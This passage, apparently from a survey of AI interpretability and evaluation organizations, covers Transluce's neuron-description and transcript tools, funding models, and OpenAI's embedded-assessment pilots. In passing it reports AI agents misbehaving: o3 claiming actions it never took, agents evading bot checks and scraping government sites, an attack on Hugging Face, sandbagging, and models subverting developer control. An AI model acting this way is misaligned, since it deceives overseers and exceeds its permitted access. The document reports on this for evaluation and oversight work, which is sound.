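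Transluce earned about a fifth of its funding from customers at the time and hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. One customer was presumably the EU AI Office, which had hired Transluce as a contractor. AI developers were apparently not customers, since Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports no revenue from them as organizations in 2025.

However, 32% of its revenue that year came from unrestricted personal donations by Anthropic employees, and 6% from similar donations by OpenAI employees. This is awkward for an organization that wants to be independent of developers. Employees often own shares in their company, so a damaging report about it could cost Transluce's donors money. Donations from Anthropic's staff could also cast doubt on Transluce's criticism of rivals such as OpenAI.

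Transluce deals with this mainly through disclosure. It publishes the percentages and promises to disclose, with each evaluation, any money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. It refuses funding that gives a donor editorial control, and it owns no shares in developers. Staff may not evaluate a company in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, although its policy allows them. These rules protect individual reports fairly well, but Transluce would still have to replace more than a third of its revenue if those donors stopped giving.

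### Describing every neuron

Two of the three tools that Transluce released at its launch were for interpretability. One was a database describing all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OpenAI had tried something similar in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, but OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* concedes that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method:

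1. They took excerpts from a million chatbot conversations and a large collection of web text, and found those on which each neuron's activation was highest or lowest. Neurons in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each one needed two descriptions.
2. An explainer model read 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed a description. It did this 25 times.
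3. A second model, the simulator, read each description and predicted how active the neuron would be on every token of some new excerpts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the description whose predictions best matched the real activations.

They measured the match by the correlation

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

where *a* is the real activation on a token, *s* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words "Applications due May 1" are 0, 4, 8 and 8. From the description "deadlines", the simulator might predict 0, 6, 8 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.97. From "numbers", it might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives only 0.52.

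This selection made a big difference. For one neuron, a vague description about technical information scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The excerpts were in several languages and shared no subject, so a person could easily have missed the pattern.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. The expert, one of the paper's authors, could revise a description after seeing its score. But the researchers had trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer, which may have given the automated descriptions an advantage. With a simulator that had no such training, the automated descriptions averaged 0.38 and the expert's averaged 0.34.

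The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. The database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. At 3.6 minutes per neuron, the expert would have needed over 27,000 hours to cover them all once. Transluce has also released a simulator for scoring explanations.

A description that scores well still leaves a lot about the neuron unexplained. Most of the test excerpts activated the neuron strongly, but Choi and colleagues found that some of the behavior they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations. The descriptions also cover only what a neuron responds to, not how the model uses it.

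### Neurons instead of sparse autoencoders

Transluce described neurons when much of the field preferred the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This avoided having to train an SAE, but many neurons are polysemantic. Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They thought this could even be useful, because such overlaps might cause some of the model's mistakes.

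Transluce's choice to study neurons looks better now than it did in 2024. In a November 2025 report, Transluce argued that researchers can trace a model's computations through a small number of neurons, without first training a transcoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay from Goodfire, found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

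### Monitor

Transluce built its second interpretability tool, Monitor, on these descriptions, which let people search a model's neurons by meaning. While Llama answers a question, Monitor shows the user which neurons are active and groups those with related descriptions. The user can then suppress or strengthen a whole group and ask again.

One early user asked how many r's are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities. The user connected these to "Rs", an abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

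The wrong answer alone would not have suggested this explanation. But the user tried it on only one question and did not report suppressing unrelated neurons for comparison. Guide Labs' concepts failed that kind of check in the triage study.

### Docent

Transluce's most established product, Docent, uses language models to search and compare transcripts, the records of what AI agents wrote and did during a task. It does not look inside models. A benchmark can produce far more transcripts than anyone has time to read, so people often look only at the final score.

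Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (February 2026) shows what a benchmark score can hide. Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out complex tasks through a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex, even though both used the same supporting software.

The Docent team ran the benchmark again and found a gap of 11.4 points. They then used Docent to compare one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same task, and identified a likely cause in under an hour. The benchmark's instructions didn't mention a time limit, and GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The newer model tended to start slow processes such as training runs or large software installations, while the older one more often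 made engineering mistakes such as corrupting a file.

On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was 7 points ahead. Transluce concludes that the regression probably came from timeouts rather than lower ability. The timeout rates support this, but the 7-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding timeouts also excludes the tasks on which slow strategies did worst. GPT-5.1 Codex might have failed some of those even with more time. Running both models without a time limit would be a better test.

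By the time of the appeal, more than 25 organizations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo and government evaluators. Docent was also part of the pre-release safety analysis of Claude 4. No one has shown that Neuronpedia has played a similar role in a developer's release process.

### Models trained to explain activations

A person reading a list of active neurons still has to work out what they mean together. Since late 2025, Transluce has been training models to do this, so that a researcher can ask questions in ordinary English about another model's activations.

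*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system with two parts. An encoder compresses the activations of the model under study into a few concepts from a large dictionary, and a decoder turns those concepts into text. To train them, the researchers cut passages of web text into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The encoder works on the activations from the middle, and the decoder has to predict the suffix from the concepts. Training minimizes

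−Σ log *p*(next token | concepts, earlier tokens of the suffix)

Suppose the middle is "we drove over the Golden Gate" and the suffix is "Bridge and paid the toll". The decoder does not receive the middle, so its information about the bridge has to come from the concepts. If the decoder gives "Bridge" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at 0.05, it adds 3.0.

This training needs no labeled examples, so the researchers can use as much web text as their budget allows. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the details matter, while these concepts are trained to help predict what comes next. Like SAEs, concept decoders can have dead features. The researchers had to add a term to the loss to keep concepts active, because without it the concepts stopped improving or got worse as training continued.

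An activation oracle is a related tool that doesn't use a dictionary of concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design. Researchers insert activations from the model under study at placeholder positions in the prompt of a copy of that model, and fine-tune the copy to answer questions about them. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method, apparently Transluce's, that inserts activations from every layer. Three quarters of its training data consists of questions about the user and predictions of surrounding text. In August 2026, Transluce published a report on scaling oracles to models with a trillion parameters.

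Outside researchers have found serious limits in activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that a fine-tuned oracle can develop blind spots and omit a concept that is present in the activations. Deception may therefore be present even when an oracle reports none. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence an oracle states in words poorly predicts whether its answer is right.

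*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) explored one remedy, which is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that mostly agree. This should remove random errors, but a blind spot would produce the same wrong answer each time. Goodfire's Tom McGrath has suggested using models like these for the final test of a finished model, but they would need to be combined with other tests.

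### From neurons to incidents

Judging by the titles on Transluce's *Research* page, six of the ten reports it published by the end of 2025 were mainly about models' internals. Of the 16 items it published in 2026, up to early November, only the one on activation oracles was clearly focused on internals. The rest were mostly evaluations, research plans and investigations of incidents.

Transluce studied model behavior from the beginning. Its third launch tool was a set of "investigator agents", models trained to find prompts that make another model misbehave. In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions that it had not taken. Later that year, its investigator agents found open models that recommended self-harm to users.

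Transluce began investigating incidents in September 2026, when it reported traces of rogue AI agents on urlquery.net, a public site that scans web addresses. A week later, it reported that agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In October, volunteers described agents that tried to get past bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, though the volunteers did not establish that any succeeded. In several cases, outsiders did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. Interpretability cannot help in such cases because investigators have only the traces the agent left behind.

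Transluce also began writing rules for evaluators. In October 2025, it hired Conrad Stosz, who had led the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as head of governance. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. In December 2025, the forum published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access, transparency and independence an evaluation needs. According to Transluce's *Governance*, more than 200 people signed the forum's September 2026 letter asking all leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them.

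AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish their policies on conflicts of interest and on disclosing flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. It treats most problems with a model's behavior separately, to preserve its freedom to publish.

### How central interpretability still is

Transluce's current research plan includes interpretability but gives it no special role. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training a model on a huge number of experiments on another model. Each experiment is a short program that changes something, such as the prompt, weights or activations, and measures the result. The oversight model would learn to predict some results from others, and would eventually turn a researcher's question into a program that tests it.

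Steinhardt's main example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test. The program checks for this using only the model's answers, not its activations. It gives the model 20 tasks, once normally and once with a label calling them a safety evaluation, and another model rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. The program counts it as sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, so a drop from 7.8 to 5.9 would count.

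Steinhardt argues that such training data can never be "wrong", because running the program gives the true result. The number the program returns is correct, but a researcher could still misinterpret it. For example, the label might lower a model's ratings by making it more cautious, even if the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

Transluce still works on interpretability, unlike Apollo, which gave it up. In 2026 it advertised a job in "scalable interpretability" with a salary of $250,000 to $500,000 (Transluce's *Research Engineer*), and its founders list interpretability among the projects they mentor at MATS (MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*). But Transluce now describes its research as work "to better understand AI model behavior", and its recent reports fit that description. Interpretability has become one of several methods it uses rather than its main offering.

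### Public tests and closed models

When Transluce launched, a reader of the founders' letter warned that the public would "Goodhart" any measure it received, meaning that the measure would become less reliable once people tried to score well on it. The reader pointed out that an evaluator who runs the tests as a service at least knows how many times a developer has tried. The number of attempts matters because if an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a developer who privately tests 20 such models has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

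Investigator agents are harder to game than a fixed list of questions because they look for new failures each time. But a developer can run a public investigator in private and fix only the failures it finds. Still, openness lets outsiders discover that a test is misleading, as Transluce did with Terminal-Bench's unstated time limit. Evaluators could keep much of both the resistance to gaming and the outside scrutiny by publishing their methods and keeping the test cases secret.

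Another reader asked how the tools could work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights were not public. Investigator agents and Docent can work on such models because they need only what a model writes and does. The neuron descriptions, Monitor and activation oracles need a model's internals, so Transluce can use them only on open models unless a developer grants it access. Even Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which promises its staff access to a model's unedited written reasoning, does not mention access to activations.

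## Nonprofit, public benefit corporation and venture funding compared

Goodfire relies on venture capital and Transluce mostly on donations. Apollo relied on grants and contracts before it took on investors in 2026. Most of the smaller organizations depend on a few donors or a single round of investment.

| Organization | Founded | Legal form | Main funders | Known total | Income from customers | Focus in 2026 |
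|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2022 | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Over $30 million for 2025 alone | Model testing, with AI developers capped at 10% of revenue | AI security, events, grants |
| Martian | By 2023 | Company | Venture investors | $9 million | Router | Routing, measuring model behavior |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Nonprofit, then PBC from 2026 | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, 50Y | $4.5 million in grants, plus a seed round | Evaluations, Watcher | Scheming, monitoring of agents |
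| Timaeus | 2023 | Nonprofit | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.9 million | None known | How structure forms in training |
| Leap Labs | 2023 | Company | Speedinvest, Open Philanthropy | About $3 million (uncertain) | Little known | Patterns in scientific data |
| Guide Labs | 2023 | Company | Initialized Capital | $9.3 million | No named customers | Interpretable language models |
| Decode Research | 2023–24 | Project of a fiscal sponsor | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund donors | At least $133,000 | None known | Neuronpedia and other tools |
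| Simplex | 2024 | Project, apparently of a fiscal sponsor | Astera Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | $721,000, plus Astera's support | None known | How models represent beliefs |
| Goodfire | 2024 | PBC | Lightspeed, Menlo, B Capital | $207 million | Contracts starting in the seven figures | Model design, biology, monitoring |
| Tilde Research | 2024 | Company | Venture investors | $8 million | None known | Cheaper training |
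| Transluce | 2024 | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Individual donors, many of them AI company employees | $11 million sought for one year | About a fifth of funding | Model behavior, incidents |

Most of these totals are minimums. The figures for Apollo and Simplex leave out what 50Y and Astera gave, and Transluce's is a target. Even so, Goodfire has probably raised more than the other ten organizations combined.

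A company that can sell shares may still raise little money. Guide Labs, Martian and Tilde each raised less than a third of what donors committed to FAR.AI for 2025.

### Who can remove the leadership, and who gets the profits

In a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, the board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive. The nonprofit has no shareholders to elect the board, and in many charities the directors choose their own successors. Donors who dislike the leadership can stop giving, but they usually can't replace it. The state's attorney general can sue if directors misuse charitable assets, and the tax authorities can penalize excessive pay or revoke the nonprofit's tax exemption.

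Charities may pay high salaries if the work justifies them, but any surplus has to stay in the organization. If a charity closes, its remaining assets go to another charity or a public purpose. A charity also can't transfer property to private owners for less than it is worth, which is presumably why an outside firm valued the intellectual property that Apollo's new company bought from the nonprofit.

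A project under a fiscal sponsor has less control over its money. The sponsor's board is legally responsible for the project but normally leaves research decisions to the founders.

In a company, including a public benefit corporation (PBC), shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Founders often hold most of the votes at first, and their share shrinks with each funding round. Venture investors also tend to negotiate board seats and a veto over major decisions, such as selling the company.

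Startups may pay dividends to shareholders but rarely do. Investors expect to profit when another company buys the startup or when it lists on a stock exchange. A 1% stake in Goodfire was worth about $12.5 million at the Series B valuation, and would be worth $50 million at the $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly considered paying.

### How enforceable is a public purpose?

The law gives outsiders little power to make a PBC's directors weigh its public purpose against the shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where most venture-backed US startups incorporate, only shareholders can sue over this balancing, and they are the people whose profits the public purpose might reduce. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which is worth $25 million at Goodfire's valuation.

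A lawsuit would also be hard to win. Courts generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a sensible person could approve. The company must report to its shareholders on the public purpose every two years, but Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report. Shareholders can vote to remove the purpose.

The PBC form is more useful to directors who already want to put the mission first. If a buyer offers a very high price, directors can refuse, or accept less from a buyer they trust more, and point to the public purpose if shareholders complain. Goodfire may have faced this choice. It reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could do more good independently (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). An ordinary company's board can usually refuse to sell too, so the PBC form probably wasn't decisive.

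OpenAI is a PBC with an unusual outside check. It began as a nonprofit, and its 2025 restructuring could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware didn't oppose it. The resulting agreement left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the company and required the foundation to appoint another director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not their intent. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. After his appointment, two of the foundation's 11 directors had no seat on the company's board, up from one. The other nine must protect the charitable mission while also answering to investors.

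The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI held charitable assets. They would have much less reason to intervene at Goodfire, which investors funded from the start. Apollo created its own check by reserving board seats for independent directors.

### What the money buys

Most of an interpretability organization's money goes on researchers and the computers they use. In its 2023 appeal, Apollo Research put the cost of a technical hire at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. Its first large grant, $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, would therefore pay for about 6 to 10 person-years:

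$1,535,480 / $250,000 ≈ 6

$1,535,480 / $150,000 ≈ 10

That is enough to employ six people for 12 to 20 months. At the same rates, Goodfire's $150 million Series B would pay for 600 to 1,000 person-years. If fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time in 2025, as Eric Ho guessed, the money could have paid all of them for at least four years.

Goodfire will get fewer person-years than this, because Apollo's rates were low even though they included a London salary, benefits, visa costs, computing and other overheads. Apollo said in the comments on its appeal that many technical jobs at safety organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area started at more than $200,000 before any of those extras. A software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000, not counting shares. At the $250,000 to $500,000 salaries that Transluce offered in 2026, the Series B would cover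 300 to 600 person-years if all of it went to salaries.

Computing also costs more for some kinds of research than for others. Apollo's interpretability team could test parameter decomposition on tiny networks, while Goodfire trains sparse autoencoders on large models and runs reinforcement learning. A company also has to pay staff to find and support customers.

The calculation also treats ten people for one year as equal to one person for ten years. Apollo said that having only about ten months of funding made planning difficult and deterred experienced candidates. Moving from one short grant to the next was especially hard for people with families. Apollo estimated that it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in its first year, which would pay for 25 to 35 people at its planning figure of $200,000 per person. It had raised less than half that amount.

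A grant doesn't have to earn a return. Goodfire would have to be worth about $3.75 billion for its Series B investors to triple their money, and more if it issued new shares.

### Three organizations inside OpenAI

In November 2026, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce agreed to carry out embedded assessments for the same AI company, which makes their different positions easier to compare. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a company with access to its non-public models and records.

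The idea had gained support in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Anthropic said it would host independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

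On November 16, OpenAI announced its first four assessors. The fourth, METR, is a nonprofit evaluator that will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The terms for the other three differ considerably:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Test four claims about whether models undermine their developers' control | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work | Monitor, debug and help align training runs |
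| Duration | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, earlier versions from training, training data, monitoring records, some staff | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
| Payment | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | – |
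| Publication | Two reports, subject to redactions | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's four claims are that training did not reward models for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Subversion here means a model undermining the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims.

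The amount of access matters a great deal for claims like these. If models attempted subversion five times during internal use and the evaluators could read a random tenth of the records, the chance that they would see none of the attempts is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. One clear attempt would disprove OpenAI's claim, but finding none in a small sample would do little to confirm it. If OpenAI chose the records itself, the evaluators couldn't calculate this chance.

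### What the evaluators may publish

Apollo is a company and Transluce is a charity, but they have similar publication rights. OpenAI can ask either to remove confidential information, and both can say publicly if the removal affected their conclusions. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow OpenAI to remove evidence behind a finding but not to request a redaction merely because the finding is unfavorable.

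Apollo has a harder time publishing what it learns from OpenAI's employees, because it must either establish the information independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce will list the access it requested and which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can appeal to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. But the public report can cover only models that OpenAI has released. This is a serious limitation because AI companies may use a model internally long before releasing it. The committee would learn of a problem in such a model, but the public might not hear about it from Transluce.

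Goodfire's work has a different purpose. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to make models safer, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work but welcomed the extra help with interpretability. Goodfire's work could well prevent more harm than a public report, because OpenAI's researchers can act on a finding immediately, but it gives outsiders less evidence about whether OpenAI is safe. Goodfire is also the only one of the three whose description centers on interpretability.

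### Who should pay an evaluator?

Apollo Research and Transluce have taken different positions on payment. Apollo says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, as in larger and more established industries. It rejects payment that depends on the result and refuses separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

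Refusing payment from OpenAI removes one reason to please it, but Transluce still relies on donors to pay its staff. Those donors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

Six people working for four months is two person-years, which would have cost $300,000 to $500,000 at Apollo's 2023 rates and probably costs more now. That is a small amount for a developer but not for a charity. An organization with a budget of around $11 million could do this once without payment. To keep such a team inside each of several developers all year, it would need either much larger donations or payment from the developers.

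*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce chairs, allows developers to pay evaluators as long as no reward depends on the findings. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control, to do no other significant business with frontier AI companies, and not to be owned or governed by them.

Goodfire fits these conditions least well. Anthropic owns some of its shares, OpenAI considered buying it, and the company may want to sell monitoring tools to developers. Anthropic's minority stake does not give it control, and the letter describes independent evaluation, which may not be the best description of Goodfire's task. But OpenAI presents all four organizations as assessors, so a reader could easily give Goodfire's findings the same weight as those of an evaluator with no such ties.

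### Altman's promise and the access OpenAI gave

Several researchers told NPR that the program was much narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI has to approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

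This restriction could matter most when an employee wants to report a problem. Evaluators can request documents they know about, but they may need an employee to tell them that an important one exists. An employee who knows that OpenAI will hear about the conversation may not start it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

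Ahmad's description and the critics' can both be accurate. Unreleased models, training records and unedited reasoning are much more than outside evaluators usually get. But this is not what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that OpenAI is meeting a separate commitment under the White House Accord, but concludes that it has not met Altman's.

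Apollo Research had set a higher standard shortly before it accepted these terms. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, which it published in late September 2026, argued that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

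On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower pilot might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale also thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

Apollo said this publicly, which is some evidence that its dependence on developers has not silenced it. But it accepted the narrower terms, and it had little bargaining power because only OpenAI can offer access to its models. A charity would have had the same problem, as Transluce's terms show.

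The pilots are also shorter than some researchers recommend. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising concerns. Transluce has such a route and expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, but its first visit will last only six weeks.

### Few donors, few customers

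The main disadvantage of philanthropy is that an organization may depend on one or two large donors. When Apollo Research appealed for money in 2023, about $1.5 million of the roughly $2.2 million it had raised came from Open Philanthropy. Decisions can also be slow because donors wait for one another. Apollo said several funders had assumed somebody else would cover the whole gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. This caution was reasonable for each donor, but it could leave a project they all liked short of money.

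Apollo was already considering investors at that point, in case philanthropic money was insufficient and evaluations turned out to be profitable.

Customers can move an organization away from its original research. Leap Labs' turn to scientific data made commercial sense, but it might have disappointed employees who joined to make AI safer.

Donor funding has not always protected interpretability research, and some investors have supported it. Apollo gave up its interpretability team while it was still a nonprofit, and the researchers continued the same work at a venture-funded company. FAR.AI and Transluce, which have no shareholders, have also put more emphasis on other subjects. Goodfire's investors have paid for parameter decomposition and for Cammarata's work on neurons, neither of which has an obvious customer.

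Those investors may become less patient. Goodfire announced its $150 million round less than a year ago, so it has not yet had to choose between basic research and running out of money. If revenue falls short of expectations, it will have to raise more money, cut costs or sell the company, and basic research would be an obvious thing to cut. A nonprofit can face similar cuts if a major donor stops giving, but no investor would profit from selling it to an AI developer.

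Revenue from enough different customers can make an organization less dependent on a single donor. An evaluator that earns most of its income from three frontier developers is about as dependent as a charity with three donors, and it also has a conflict of interest because its funders are the companies it is supposed to criticize. FAR.AI's 10% cap largely avoids this conflict. Government contracts, such as those FAR.AI and Transluce have had with the EU AI Office, are a useful alternative.

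Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, could also help, because far more companies use coding agents than train frontier models. If thousands of companies bought it, Apollo could afford to lose OpenAI as a customer. But if OpenAI or Anthropic became a major buyer of Watcher, Apollo would have the kind of additional business with a developer that the forum, in its letter, tells evaluators to avoid.

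## Hiring, training programs and career paths

Most of the funding described so far pays for researchers, but few people had the right training when these organizations started. Newcomers could get it from programs such as ARENA, a short course in London, and MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors. As of 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists 631 participants since late 2021. Most participants study subjects other than interpretability, and the new interpretability organizations could have hired only a small fraction of that total.

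### From a course to a job

A newcomer typically goes through four steps, though many people skip some of them:

1. They learn the basics alone or on a course such as ARENA.
2. They do a research project under an experienced mentor, at MATS or a similar program such as Pivotal or LASR Labs.
3. They publish the result as a paper, a forum post or a software tool.
4. They use that work and a reference from the mentor to apply for a longer fellowship, a grant or a job.

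ARENA is a five-week course with one week on interpretability. Participants study induction heads, superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders, and reproduce results from important papers. About 370 people applied for 30 places on the course that began in January 2026, according to ARENA. The 29 who attended rated their confidence in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 7.0 afterward. They thought learning the same material alone would have taken about three weeks.

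ARENA concludes that the week turned beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to research. That seems optimistic, since its evidence is how confident participants felt at the end of a course they had greatly enjoyed. A week is probably enough to learn to follow interpretability research, but most people would need longer to learn to do it well.

The participants also had more experience than typical beginners. Seven had or were working toward doctorates in technical fields, and seven had been software engineers for at least a year. When the course ended, four were in the hiring process for technical AI safety jobs, and 24 of the other 25 were applying or planning to apply. According to ARENA, earlier participants had gone on to MATS, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

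### How MATS selects and pays its fellows

The next MATS program runs for 12 weeks from January 19, 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, up from $4,800 in summer 2023, and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical projects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. More than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. Extensions last 6 to 12 months and pay $7,680 a month. A newcomer who does ARENA, MATS and an extension spends 10 to 16 months in training, not counting the months of waiting between them.

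Interpretability belongs to the program's empirical track, for which MATS selects fellows in three stages:

1. Applicants describe their background, answer some questions, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test.
2. Those who pass take one or two tests of research judgment and programming. The programming test takes three to five hours. The successful ones then apply to work with particular mentors.
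3. Mentors review these applications, often with an interview or a trial task, and rank the people they want. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, the first round with a central review. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the process, reports that about 600 reached the mentors and about 120, or roughly one in 18 applicants, received offers.

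In that round, a language model scored the applications that passed a first screening. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the same analysis, gives the formula for the empirical track:

score = 0.50·*R* + 0.35·*T* + 0.15·*S*

Here *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical skills and *S* for soft skills. Machine learning engineering makes up half of *T*, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The formula also multiplies *R* by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in a neighboring field and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one.

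*MATS fellow selection* found that interpretability mentors cared a lot about mathematics and research skills, whereas mentors in AI control preferred software engineering and soft skills. Using a single formula to score applicants for all of them could therefore reject mathematicians whom an interpretability mentor would have wanted. For example, if a physicist earns 8 out of 10 for research in a distant field, the formula counts this as only 4.8, which lowers the total by 1.6 points. Scoring 10 instead of 5 in mathematics would add back only 0.35 points.

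The analysis also casts doubt on the use of a standard programming test in admissions. Over three rounds, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of their work. This may be partly because most of those admitted had good scores, which leaves little variation to measure. But all the information in the applications together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round, so many rejected applicants might have done just as well.

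Neel Nanda, the best-known interpretability mentor at MATS, runs a separate application process. For summer 2026, he planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online phase and about eight of them into the 12-week program, according to MATS (2025). Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applicants to Nanda first spend about ten hours on an interpretability problem and present what they find. The project takes longer than a programming test, but it is much closer to the job, and applicants can show the result to other employers.

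### What employers ask for

In 2023, Apollo Research advertised for one to three people for its interpretability team and two to four for evaluations. It would not publicly describe its new approach to interpretability because it worried that the information could be dangerous, but it said the daily work would resemble published projects on sparse coding, superposition and circuits. The announcement set no degree requirement, and a self-taught newcomer could prepare by reproducing those projects.

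Goodfire offers three-month fellowships. Its *Research Fellow* posting requires previous machine learning research and a strong technical background, but lists interpretability experience as a preference. In its announcement for fall 2025, Goodfire (2025) said people with deep experience in a neighboring field did not need a background in interpretability. It was particularly interested in engineers who wanted to change fields, and listed large-scale reinforcement learning, signal processing and distributed systems among the useful skills.

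In 2026, Transluce advertised for an interpretability engineer with experience in fine-tuning language models, designing architectures and creating evaluations. The engineer would help scale its methods to trillion-parameter models. The MATS fellows Transluce mentors should be experienced software engineers or talented researchers, but machine learning experience is only a bonus, according to MATS's *Transluce*.

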